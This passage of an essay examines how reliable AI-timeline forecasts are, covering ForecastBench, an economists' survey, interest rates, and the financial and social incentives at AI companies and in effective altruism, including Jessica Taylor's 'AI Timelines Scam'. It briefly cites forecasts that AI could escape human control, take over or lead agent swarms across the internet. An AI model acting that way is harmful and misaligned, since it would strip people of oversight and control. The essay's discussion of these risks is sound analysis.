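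Superforecasters had lost that lead by July 2026, when a system from Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on those questions and several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute acknowledges that a comparison with a 2024 score gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. Parity also falls short of the clear win that the question required, but even the most optimistic group on the panel seems to have predicted too late a date.

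### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

Participants' records in the 2022 tournament don't show whose forecasts for 2050 or 2100 to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. Among the AI Digest respondents, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their 2025 forecasts as people who expected them later. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

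The results therefore don't justify dismissing sceptics of short timelines as bad forecasters, or claiming that the best forecasters agree with the sceptics. However, the 2022 tournament was a weak test, because only four of the resolved questions were about AI capabilities, and a participant's accuracy on the price of hydrogen is little evidence of her judgement of AI.

People may also forecast differently when the outcome is far off. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The organisers suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when the result is less likely to embarrass them. If so, a good record on questions that resolve soon reflects more care than forecasters take with questions about 2100, and this would be true of sceptics too.

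In 2023, the superforecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and his colleagues published a rare test of long-range forecasts, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They checked predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster over time on topics where specialists had no short-run advantage.

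This suggests comparing groups topic by topic. Domain experts' forecasts were closer than superforecasters' to all four AI results in the 2022 tournament, which is a modest reason to give the experts' longer-range AI forecasts more weight. But the 1988 and 1997 forecasts concerned things that rarely change, and a specialist's advantage on nuclear weapons may not carry over to a technology that improves every few months. The groups can be compared again in 2030, because in 2022 superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%.

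### Skilled forecasters who expect AGI soon

Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with excellent tournament records, is the best-known counterexample to the idea that success in tournaments reliably makes people sceptical of radical change. In early 2023 its central estimate for the arrival of AGI was around the early 2040s, whereas superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060. Thirteen of Samotsvety's forecasters also gave a 25% chance that AI would escape human control and take over by 2100, provided no catastrophe of any kind happened before advanced AI arrived. The tournament's superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by then. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap.

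Eli Lifland, who has ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting platform run by the RAND Corporation, expects AGI even sooner. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, although his own median for AGI was around 2031, later than in the scenario. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree more about what high benchmark scores mean than about how fast scores will rise, so a tournament on benchmarks can't settle their main disagreement.

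Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so the two are not independent examples. The group's members chose to work together and to spend a lot of time on AI, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject and worried about it from the start. We can't infer what the average successful forecaster thinks from a few such people, but they do show that someone can reach the top of the rankings while expecting radical change, and keep expecting it afterwards.

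## Surveys that lower the reputational stakes

Tournament results can show that a forecaster was wrong, but not whether she believed her forecast. If economists privately expect AI to transform the economy but hide this to protect their reputations, they should predict bigger changes when their forecasts are anonymous.

The most detailed survey of this kind ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public how AI would affect the US economy. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the rest worked on AI policy at think tanks and similar organisations.

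### How private the answers were

Karger and colleagues published medians, averages and distributions for each group, and left names off the written explanations they quoted. Readers can't tell what any particular economist predicted, but the researchers could, and they emailed people whose answers looked inconsistent or implausible to suggest a second look. They flagged any forecast of annual growth above 30%, for example, but told people they could keep answers they believed. Some of the growth forecasts were slightly lower after people revised their answers and the researchers removed those that were still incoherent.

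Several of the researchers are academic economists, so a respondent worried about their reputation still had colleagues reading their answers. But those colleagues included Philip Trammell and Basil Halperin, who have both written seriously about transformative AI and were unlikely to ridicule a high forecast.

The economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours of work. They could also win one of ten $500 prizes for the best written reasoning, but there was no prize for accuracy. Rewarding people for impressive reasoning is a little like rewarding them for seeming well informed, which in theory leads them to adjust their forecasts away from what they believe. The sums were small, though, and nobody's job depended on the result.

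Before giving their odds on AI progress, respondents also read that an earlier panel of experts had on average put 30% on slow progress, 48% on moderate and 22% on rapid. An economist who privately expected rapid progress could therefore have put 22% or more on it without looking eccentric, but the average economist put 14%.

### What they forecast

The survey described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days. Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts in 2030 would most often choose each description.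 They then forecast economic growth overall and under each scenario:

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Annual growth, 2045–49 | Annual growth, 2045–49, after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists expected considerable progress in AI, but their growth forecast was barely above the 2.4% average of the previous five years. These answers are consistent with each other. For 2025–29, the median economist forecast growth of 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these figures by the economists' average probabilities gives

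0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% = 2.5%

which is also their overall forecast for those years. If they were hiding a belief in explosive growth, they must have hidden it in their answers about each scenario as well.

It would be hard to tell from an economist's overall forecast whether she expected rapid AI progress to bring very high growth. If she expected it to bring 10% growth but gave rapid progress a 14% chance, her overall forecast, weighted by the probability of each scenario, would be only 3.4%. The forecasts that assume rapid progress are more informative. Assuming that AI had surpassed people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist gave only a one-in-ten chance that growth in 2045–49 would reach 7% or more.

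Economists most often mentioned slow adoption in their written explanations. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. The economists also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips, according to Karger and colleagues. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

The same economists were less restrained about work. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for roughly ten million of the lost jobs. People who were only afraid of sounding alarmist would probably have predicted a smaller drop here too.

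### Hidden timelines

The economists gave almost the same odds of moderate or rapid AI progress as the AI experts, but they didn't expect it to make the economy grow much faster. A critic who thinks they hid their views would have to argue that they did so about growth but not about what AI will be able to do.

Answers varied more within groups than between them. The average estimate of the chance of slow progress ranged from 38% to 45% across the four groups. But the middle half of economists' answers ran from 17% to 60%, and the range among AI experts was almost identical.

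Karger and colleagues also measured what the economists disagreed about. They asked each economist for a low, a middle and a high growth forecast, fitted a probability curve to the answers, and pooled the curves. They then divided the total variance for 2025–29 into four parts:

- 79% came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario.
- 16% came from disagreement about growth within a scenario.
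- 5% came from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario would happen.
- 0.3% came from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were.

Disagreement about AI's economic effects therefore mattered about fifty times as much as disagreement about AI progress. But timelines may still matter, since the last figure is tiny partly because the economists expected AI to have modest effects. The top quarter of economists gave rapid progress at least a 20% chance, and the bottom quarter gave it 7% or less. Since they thought rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, a 13-point difference in probability changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 points. If they had thought it would bring 30% growth, the same difference would have changed the forecast by more than three points.

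Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may also be disagreement about AI, because two people who assumed "rapid progress" could have imagined machines with quite different abilities, especially by 2050. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because respondents described broadly similar technology in their written explanations.

They also compared their results with a February 2026 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its respondents thought rapid AI progress was more likely, but their forecasts of economic growth were about the same.

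### Official forecasts and senior economists

The economists' growth forecast for 2025–29 was higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight ranged from 1.9% to 2.1%, and only the White House budget office's was higher, at 2.8%. For 2045–49, the two other available forecasts were 1.3% and 1.6%, about a percentage point below the economists' 2.5%.

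The difference may partly arise because institutions shade their published forecasts and economists speak more freely in a confidential survey. Anonymity can't be the whole explanation, though, because one of the eight lower forecasts came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members also answer without their names attached. The respondents in the AI survey had spent hours thinking about AI, and many of them study it. They also saw a graph of past growth as they answered. Someone who started from the recent average of 2.4% and added a little for AI would arrive at 2.5%, even if they were no more optimistic in private than in public.

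The results also give some evidence on whether seniority affects forecasts. If young economists are cautious because they need a permanent post, older ones should make bolder forecasts. The economists who took part were younger than the invited group as a whole, and more of them were European. Only 26% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of the invited group. Karger and colleagues therefore gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. This left the overall growth forecast at 2.5% but lowered the 2045–49 forecast under rapid AI progress from 4.0% to 3.5%.

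If junior economists were simply more cautious, we would expect the opposite result. This one fits Prendergast and Stole's model of rash beginners better, although older economists may also just have seen more technologies disappoint. The researchers adjusted for experience and continent together, so North Americans could account for the whole change. With only 69 economists, it could also be chance. But the adjustment made the forecast for work more dramatic, lowering the share of adults expected to have or want a job in 2050 after rapid progress from 58% to 55%. This suggests that the senior and North American economists were not more timid about everything.

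The survey provides almost no evidence about the most famous economists. Karger and colleagues invited Nobel laureates, highly ranked authors and members of a well-known expert panel, but only two of them are in the final sample. About 63% of the economists who took part had never published in the five leading journals, compared with 44% of those invited.

### Economists who answer under their own names

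Famous economists answer questions about AI on the panels of the Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago's business school. It publishes their names, votes, comments and confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. In a poll that seems to date from 2023, it asked whether AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person 10 to 30 years later. Of the 38 American panellists who answered, 18 agreed, 19 were uncertain and one, William Nordhaus, disagreed, according to the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*.

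More of the eminent economists chose "uncertain" than "disagree", though "disagree" should have been popular if they feared looking gullible. "Uncertain" avoids commitment and can never turn out to be wrong. When the same poll asked whether AI would do substantially more for growth than the internet had, the number of uncertain panellists rose to 25. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford gave her confidence as 10 out of 10 and explained, "I am confident that this is uncertain." Theory predicts such vagueness from experts who care about their reputation, but honest people also answer this way when they don't know.

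In late 2025 the centre asked whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next ten years. Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports that, weighted by confidence, 46% of the American panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. The European panel gave nearly the same answers. Daron Acemoglu, who had been uncertain in the earlier poll, now disagreed. His was a minority view among these economists, which makes it harder to argue that he was protecting his reputation by staying with the consensus.

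Neither the word "substantial" nor the statement that economists signed in July 2026 commits anyone to a number. A few panellists, however, gave numbers. Olivier Blanchard thought it more likely than not that AI would raise productivity growth by at least half a percentage point. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics suggested 0.6 to 1.3 points in his comment to the Clark Center, and called this significant.

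In the confidential survey, the median economist expected annual total factor productivity growth to rise from about 1% to 1.2% in 2025–29 and 1.5% in 2045–49, increases of 0.2 and 0.5 points. The figures Blanchard and Reis gave under their own names are only roughly comparable, but they were at least as high. They should have been lower if economists were shading their public forecasts. The two aren't a fair sample, though, because people with a definite view are more likely to write down a number, and famous professors may feel freer than their colleagues. A proper test would tell a randomly chosen half of a group of economists that their forecasts would appear under their names. Karger and colleagues had no such comparison group.

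### What interest rates imply

Investors can act on an unfashionable belief without announcing it, and they make money if they are right. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that their beliefs about AI should show up in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to die in an AI catastrophe also have less reason to save. Lenders would therefore have to offer a higher return to attract savings whether AI turned out well or badly. In a simple version of the theory,

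real interest rate = impatience + annual risk of extinction + γ × growth

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose γ is 1, impatience adds 1%, and nobody expects extinction. With steady growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone knew that growth would jump to 10% after 15 years, the rate on a 30-year loan would be about 7%.

Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating it.

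This is reasonable evidence that investors weren't confident of a transformation, but they may still have thought one was possible. Suppose investors in the example give the jump to 10% growth only a 14% chance, the same chance that economists gave to rapid AI progress. The 30-year rate then rises only from 3% to 3.3%. The increase is small because investors value a bond mainly for what it will pay them if they stay relatively poor, and in this case they probably will. Changes in government borrowing or inflation risk could easily hide an increase that small.

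Critics have also questioned whether interest rates would rise at all. One, in a reply in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objected that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mainly creates new and better products, for example, people might want to save their money until they can buy them, which would push rates down. Another critic doubted that people who feared extinction would borrow.

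Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, reached the opposite conclusion. In his model, households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, which pushes one-year interest rates to 10–16%. If he is right, low rates are stronger evidence against short timelines than Chow and colleagues thought.

Markets don't entirely remove the reputational stakes. Many large investors are professionals who manage other people's money, and Keynes had such investors in mind when he wrote about the safety of failing conventionally. A fund manager who bets on explosive growth in 2040 may lose money for years before anyone can tell whether the bet was wise, and her clients may withdraw their money in the meantime. Even if she is right, the payoff may be worth little to her, because it would come when almost everyone was rich, or not at all if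 AI had killed them.

Share prices give a more optimistic picture. When the Clark Center asked about AI and growth, Pete Klenow of Stanford commented that stock market investors seemed to expect an increase. But investors who expect large profits from an AI company can pay a lot for it without expecting the whole economy to grow at 10%. Economists can also see the boom and doubt that it will last. According to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), macroeconomists in another survey in December 2026 expected growth to continue but thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession.

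### A participant who forecast 32% growth

Peter McCluskey took part in Karger and colleagues' survey as a superforecaster and wrote about it in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). He hadn't kept his answers, but published the ones he gave to equivalent questions in February 2026. He put the chance of rapid progress at 49%, higher than any other superforecaster did, and the chance of slow progress at 3%. His median forecast for US economic growth from 2030 to 2050 was 32% a year, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 85%.

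He had expected to disagree with the others, but the size of the gap shocked him, and he still found it partly puzzling after considering several explanations. One possible explanation, which Karger and colleagues also raise, is that the others relied too heavily on past growth rates. He thinks they applied ordinary models of how technology spreads to a world where those models would fail. Companies run mostly by AI could replace slower competitors instead of waiting for them to adopt it, and robots could boost the economy the way rapid population growth does.

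McCluskey suspects that many participants imagined AI progress stopping before it would have required them to make unusual predictions about later decades. He doesn't suggest that anyone was lying, and someone could do this without thinking about what colleagues would say.

His own forecast, which he was willing to defend publicly, is evidence that the survey allowed extreme answers. But he is only one person. He expects many of the forecasts to prove too cautious by a factor of about ten, and that depends on his view of AI being right.

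### Who took part, and what they had learned to believe

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 of them, about 3%, finished the survey. The rate was even lower at AI companies, where 30 of roughly 2,200 contacts finished. McCluskey would have expected AI experts to forecast growth for 2050 five or ten times higher than these experts did. He wonders whether the employees who saw the least impact from AI were the most willing to take time away from work. This is plausible because the survey took eight hours on average, and it would make AI experts look more like economists than they really are.

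Nonresponse could bias the economists' forecasts in either direction. Economists who think transformative AI is a silly idea probably wouldn't spend eight hours on a survey about it, even at $100 an hour, which would make the sample's forecasts too bold. Those who take the idea very seriously may have been too busy working on it to respond. Reweighting by experience and continent can't correct for either problem, because it works only if the senior economists who answered think like those who didn't.

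A confidential survey also can't reveal how a profession shapes what its members sincerely believe. One economist in the survey wrote that their forecasts for 2050 became "weird" at the extremes. For the best case, which they called a material utopia for all, they entered 20% growth, though they recognised that such numbers become somewhat meaningless. McCluskey thought this economist could see the future they were forecasting but balked at putting a useful number on it. Yet readers of the published survey could not have connected the number with the economist. Economists may give a low number even in private because their training has made it the only one that seems reasonable to them.

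## Who gains from short timelines

Like economists, people who expect AGI within a few years have employers, funders and colleagues, and for some of them a lot of money depends on the date.

### What an early date is worth to a company

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to check because the company went public in November 2026. Investors valued it at about $2 trillion on the first day of trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). At the offer price, Dario Amodei and his six co-founders held shares worth nearly $150 billion.

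Anthropic has also promised to pay for vast amounts of computing. It had $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments and third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue. Some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). Revenue was still rising, but its growth had slowed and the company had gone back to an operating loss (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

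Investors will finance spending on this scale only if they expect revenue to grow enormously, and they care when the growth comes. Suppose they think that AI able to do most office work would be worth $1 trillion to a company on the day it arrived, and they discount future gains by 15% a year. If they expect it in three years, it is worth

$1 trillion / 1.15³ = $658 billion

today. If they expect it in ten years, it is worth only $247 billion. Founders who owned a tenth of the company would be about $41 billion richer with the earlier date, even though the technology is the same in both cases. Fixed payments add to the pressure, because revenue that arrives in ten years can't pay a bill that is due in three.

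But investors don't have to believe in AGI to put money into AI. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* is a December 2025 critique from within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and supports much of the work on AI safety. The critic had read many analysts' reports, and even the optimistic analysts expected AI to be something like a useful extension of computers and the internet. A reader added that better models could be extremely valuable even if they only made office workers more productive. An executive can therefore raise a lot of money without naming a date for AGI, although an early date should still raise the price investors will pay.

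Company staff also know things outsiders don't. They work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and they see early training data on future models months in advance, as Axios pointed out. The people with the strongest financial reason to predict AGI soon are therefore also among the best informed about it. When one of them gives a short timeline, an outsider can't easily tell whether it comes from the financial incentive or the better information.

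### Grants and urgency at safety organisations

Safety organisations work with much smaller sums. One reader who replied to the EA critic estimated that the movement has a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year, whereas Anthropic takes in $300 million in less than two days.

A small grant can still determine whether a small organisation survives, and a danger that looks close attracts journalists, donors and recruits. Universities and think tanks also sell advice, so if they announce that a new technology brings great opportunities and risks, they are advertising the need for their own expertise.

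However, they may not need a very short timeline for this. The same reader argued that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade is enough to justify what the movement spends on it. A donor who agrees won't give much more to an organisation that claims 50%. But another participant replied that the money might otherwise go to nuclear disarmament or better international relations, and that some AI safety strategies could make catastrophe more likely. The difference between 10% and 50% matters a lot to a donor who compares causes in this way.

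Safety researchers can also seem more confident that AI will arrive early than they are, because it may be sensible to plan for a date they think unlikely. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt made this argument in a paper on how to spread safety research over time. If AI arrives early, people will have done less safety research by then, so each extra piece will matter more.

Suppose a field of 500 researchers gives advanced AI a 20% chance of arriving in 5 years and an 80% chance of arriving in 25. They will have done 2,500 years of work in the first case and 12,500 in the second. If each extra year of work is worth less in proportion to the total already done, a year spent on research that helps only in the early case is worth

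0.20 / 2,500 = 0.00008

and a year spent on research that helps only in the late case is worth

0.80 / 12,500 = 0.000064

The researchers should spend the next year working on the case where AI arrives early, even though they think it probably won't. An outsider who judged their beliefs by their projects would think they expected AI within five years. Some researchers might come to believe this themselves. To guard against that, one participant in a discussion of this argument insisted on estimating the probabilities first and only then weighting them by importance.

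Some safety advocates don't think short timelines help their cause. In a discussion of *Enough about AI timelines*, one argued that timelines are a poor way to persuade the public or the elite, because they cause panic and lead people to quibble about the forecast instead of facing the evidence of danger.

### Standing in a community

In a community where most people expect AGI soon, a newcomer who agrees seems to understand the problem, while one who doubts it has to justify being there. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* describes the people who repeatedly make near-term predictions as insular, intolerant of disagreement and more like a subculture than a scientific community.

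This is one opponent's impression, but members have described milder versions of the same pressure. One complained in 2019 that people in the community answered long-term plans with "but timelines are short", often without making serious ten-year plans of their own. Another recalled that reading a critique of short timelines had felt like permission to stop treating them as central, so that person had presumably felt some pressure to keep them central.

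On the other hand, both recent critiques appeared on effective altruists' own forum. The first person to reply to the December 2025 post agreed that effective altruists were overestimating how close AGI was, and objected mainly to the critic's confidence. A community that punished all dissent wouldn't behave like this, although the replies aren't evidence about people who had already left.

Departures alone can shift a community's forecasts substantially. Suppose 100 people are evenly split between believers in short timelines and doubters. If 5% of the believers and 20% of the doubters leave each year, about 39 believers and 16 doubters remain after five years, and the doubters' share has fallen from 50% to 30%. This could happen without any hostility toward doubters, since a person who thinks AGI is 40 years away has less reason to stay in a job preparing for it.

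### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor discussed several of these incentives together in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued, less harshly than the title suggests, that social and financial pressures distort estimates of when AI will arrive, mostly toward earlier dates.

Taylor first argued that a project leader who asks for a large grant has to claim that the project is worth that much, and that an AI project is worth more if it can succeed soon. In 2009, for example, the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a simulation of the human brain within ten years. Markram's Human Brain Project got €1.3 billion from the European Union, by Taylor's account, but it did not produce the simulation.

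Fear of a rival can also raise money. In 1982, Japan began a project to build intelligent machines, spent about $400 million on it, and largely failed. Taylor thought people had used the threat of such projects to justify spending more on AI at home. The Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative fits this account. According to *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute's 2025 critique of the industry, the initiative drew support from anxiety about Japan, cost a billion dollars, and also failed.

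The next premise was that secrecy protects short timelines from scrutiny. Taylor described an unnamed organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, but kept many of its reasons secret because publishing them would help other people build AGI even sooner. Outsiders could not check such a forecast. Taylor saw the same problem when people said that safety-minded researchers had to build AGI first and discuss their strategy in private.

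Finally, Taylor argued that the field sidelines its critics. AI researchers had shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he argued in 1965 that their methods could not produce general intelligence. In 2018, when the psychologist Gary Marcus repeated his criticisms of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, some researchers replied that everybody already knew its limits, that he should propose an alternative, or that he should raise the matter within the field rather than in the press.

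The demand for an alternative matters most to the argument because it excludes critics who think the current plan won't work but don't know what will. If only people with their own plan for building AGI may criticise the current one, every acceptable criticism comes with a new reason to think that AGI is on its way.

Taylor ended by citing a survey in which 73% of technology executives said they expected AGI within ten years (by 2029). Taylor took this as a sign that the distortion had spread far beyond a small community.

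### What Taylor's readers answered

Several readers objected to the word "scam". One said that Taylor alternated between accusing people of lying and accusing them of honest but biased reasoning, which are very different charges. Taylor replied that such dynamics work the same way whether or not the people involved are aware of them, and often depend on their staying unaware.

The same reader agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about timelines. But he said that most advocates of short timelines he knew worked at nonprofits, and that many of Taylor's targets were professors. Few people in the discussion had taken their timelines from industry, so they could learn little from a bias there. Someone else answered that nonprofits and academics have even more reason than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous. That may be true, but it is a motive to exaggerate how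 dangerous the technology is, not how soon it will arrive, which was the subject of Taylor's essay.

Readers also complained that Taylor had counted only one side's biases. In 2019 many AI researchers considered long timelines more respectable and feared that hype would lead to another "AI winter", when disappointed funders abandon the field. The deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had both said publicly that AGI was far away. A researcher who said that AGI was distant but that ordinary AI would change everything could attract excitement and funding without having to think about the risks.

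Taylor accepted that this was a pressure toward mainstream opinions, including fairly long timelines, but said that it didn't cancel the pressures described in the essay. She added that nobody could expect her to prove that no equally good case existed on the other side. That seems a fair defence of writing about one bias, but it is a weaker defence of her claim that estimates lean toward early dates overall, because that claim depends on comparing the pressures in each direction. One critic suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would at least have produced evidence about pressures in both directions.

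Taylor's account of how Gary Marcus was treated held up poorly. Zachary Lipton, an AI professor Taylor had quoted, wrote that the quotation lacked context and that he was considerably more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was. Another reader noticed that Dreyfus's opponents had attacked him for denying that AGI was close, whereas Marcus's opponents seemed annoyed that he implied anyone serious believed it was. Taylor added notes to the essay in response and clarified that some of Marcus's critics were promoting long timelines. The point about demanding alternatives still stands, but it describes a bad habit of argument more than a campaign for early dates.

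One reader compared secrecy about AGI to secrecy about nuclear weapons, where scientists had good reasons not to discuss openly whether a bomb was possible. The discussion also produced a compromise in which a forecaster publishes her probabilities and says how much of her reasoning she is withholding. Outsiders still can't check the withheld reasoning, but they know how much of it there is.

The most basic objection was that someone's motive for making an argument doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Taylor left most of the technical case against AGI soon to Marcus, and wrote that she would have written a different essay, or none, if she had found the technical case for it convincing. Readers who did find that case convincing therefore had little reason to change their minds. Six years later, one participant who had been sceptical in 2019 admitted badly underestimating AI's practical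 and economic importance, and thought the people who talked it up had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

### Soon and dangerous are different claims

Critics still make Taylor's charge, but most of the recent versions are about how dangerous AI is, and only some are about when it will arrive. A person can believe AI is dangerous without believing it will arrive soon, and vice versa. An investor might expect AGI in 2029 and think it will be safe, while a philosopher might think it will probably kill everyone, but not before 2080.

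The AI Now Institute focuses mainly on timing. It argues that companies' pitch to investors centers on the claim that AGI is near, and that this claim keeps money flowing into the computing infrastructure they need. The term AGI is also vague enough to suit this purpose. The institute cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. The institute also argues that people who warn of existential risk help the industry by making flawed systems sound all-powerful.

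Other critics focus on AI companies' warnings of danger. The linguist Emily Bender described these warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" in a BBC article that Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) summarises. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and notes that technology leaders who used to talk about threats to civilisation now talk about lost jobs. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can't do anything about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

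Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco executives who met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. In his view, AI companies avoid regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks instead of casting doubt on present ones. Companies also publish frightening details that no one requires them to disclose. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI told one such story about GPT-4 without mentioning how people had prompted and helped it.

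These critics may be right about marketing, but their examples are weak evidence about timelines. Each warning would advertise a powerful product whether the danger was two years away or thirty. Investors have a clear reason to pay more for an AI company if they expect powerful AI soon, whereas danger could bring lawsuits, regulation and frightened customers. Bankers wanted AI companies to tone down the fear before selling shares, according to The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026). If that report is right, the bankers didn't expect fear to help sell shares.

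Anthropic didn't tone down its warnings much for investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the 335 pages in the company's October 2026 prospectus cover risks to investors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies have to disclose risks when they sell shares and may be sued over omissions, so a long list is poor evidence of either salesmanship or sincere alarm. Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), is also a claim about danger and has no date.

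Amodei did give a date the month before, in September, when he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. This warning could both impress investors and alarm voters. It also commits him to a claim that people can start to check in 2027, though the words "could be capable" make it harder to prove him wrong.

### What a bold date can cost

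A missed date does less damage to a forecaster's reputation if she can easily explain it away. The EA critic gives the example of Elon Musk, who has said almost every year since about 2018 that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within roughly a year. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within six months. When the six months were up, he said this was true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, and then, when pressed, that it was true of many teams there but not all. Both men continued to raise money after their deadlines had passed.

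A failed forecast may hurt other people more than the forecaster. *Consider chilling out in 2028* describes a family who had lived through warnings about overpopulation, the millennium computer bug and the end of the Mayan calendar, and who treated each new alarm, including climate change, as more of the same. If the public lumps forecasters together like this, a forecaster who predicts 2027 gets attention now, and a careful colleague who predicts 2045 loses some of her audience when 2027 passes quietly. People tend to give too little weight to harm they share with others.

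Warnings can also bring political trouble. Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the company nevertheless has no plans to change its behaviour. President Trump had already said in February 2026 that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about how the government could use AI, though, rather than about any forecast.

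An executive who says that overwhelmingly powerful AI is two years away also gives people reason to ask why the company is racing to build it. Voters may then oppose the data centres it needs. Reuters suggests that AI arguably helped candidates sceptical of data centres in the US midterm elections of November 2026. But heavy regulation can protect a rich company from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply, so a warning that leads to new rules isn't always against the company's interest.

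### Sceptics have audiences too

People who doubt short timelines also earn money and attention from their views. Bender co-wrote the book *The AI Con*, and Marcus has built a large readership as a critic of the industry. Newspapers can sell a column about hype as easily as one about extinction. Organisations that campaign against AI's present harms, such as its effects on workers and the environment, compete with safety groups for politicians' attention and gain more if people believe AGI is far off.

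A sceptic with a loyal audience is tempted to tell it what it wants to hear, much as an enthusiast is. Her readers follow her for her scepticism, and some will leave if she says a new model impressed her. She has far less money at stake than a founder with shares in Anthropic, but she may still care a great deal about keeping an audience of a few thousand.

Sceptics can also make forecasts that can't be proved wrong. The EA critic wrote in December 2025 that there was very probably an AI bubble and that it would burst eventually, perhaps in six months and perhaps in three years. If it doesn't burst, the critic can always wait another year, just as other forecasters can keep moving AGI back a year. The critic made a riskier claim in writing that generative AI could do little of practical or financial value for businesses. Anthropic's 2026 revenue counts heavily against that claim, though it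 doesn't show when AGI will arrive.

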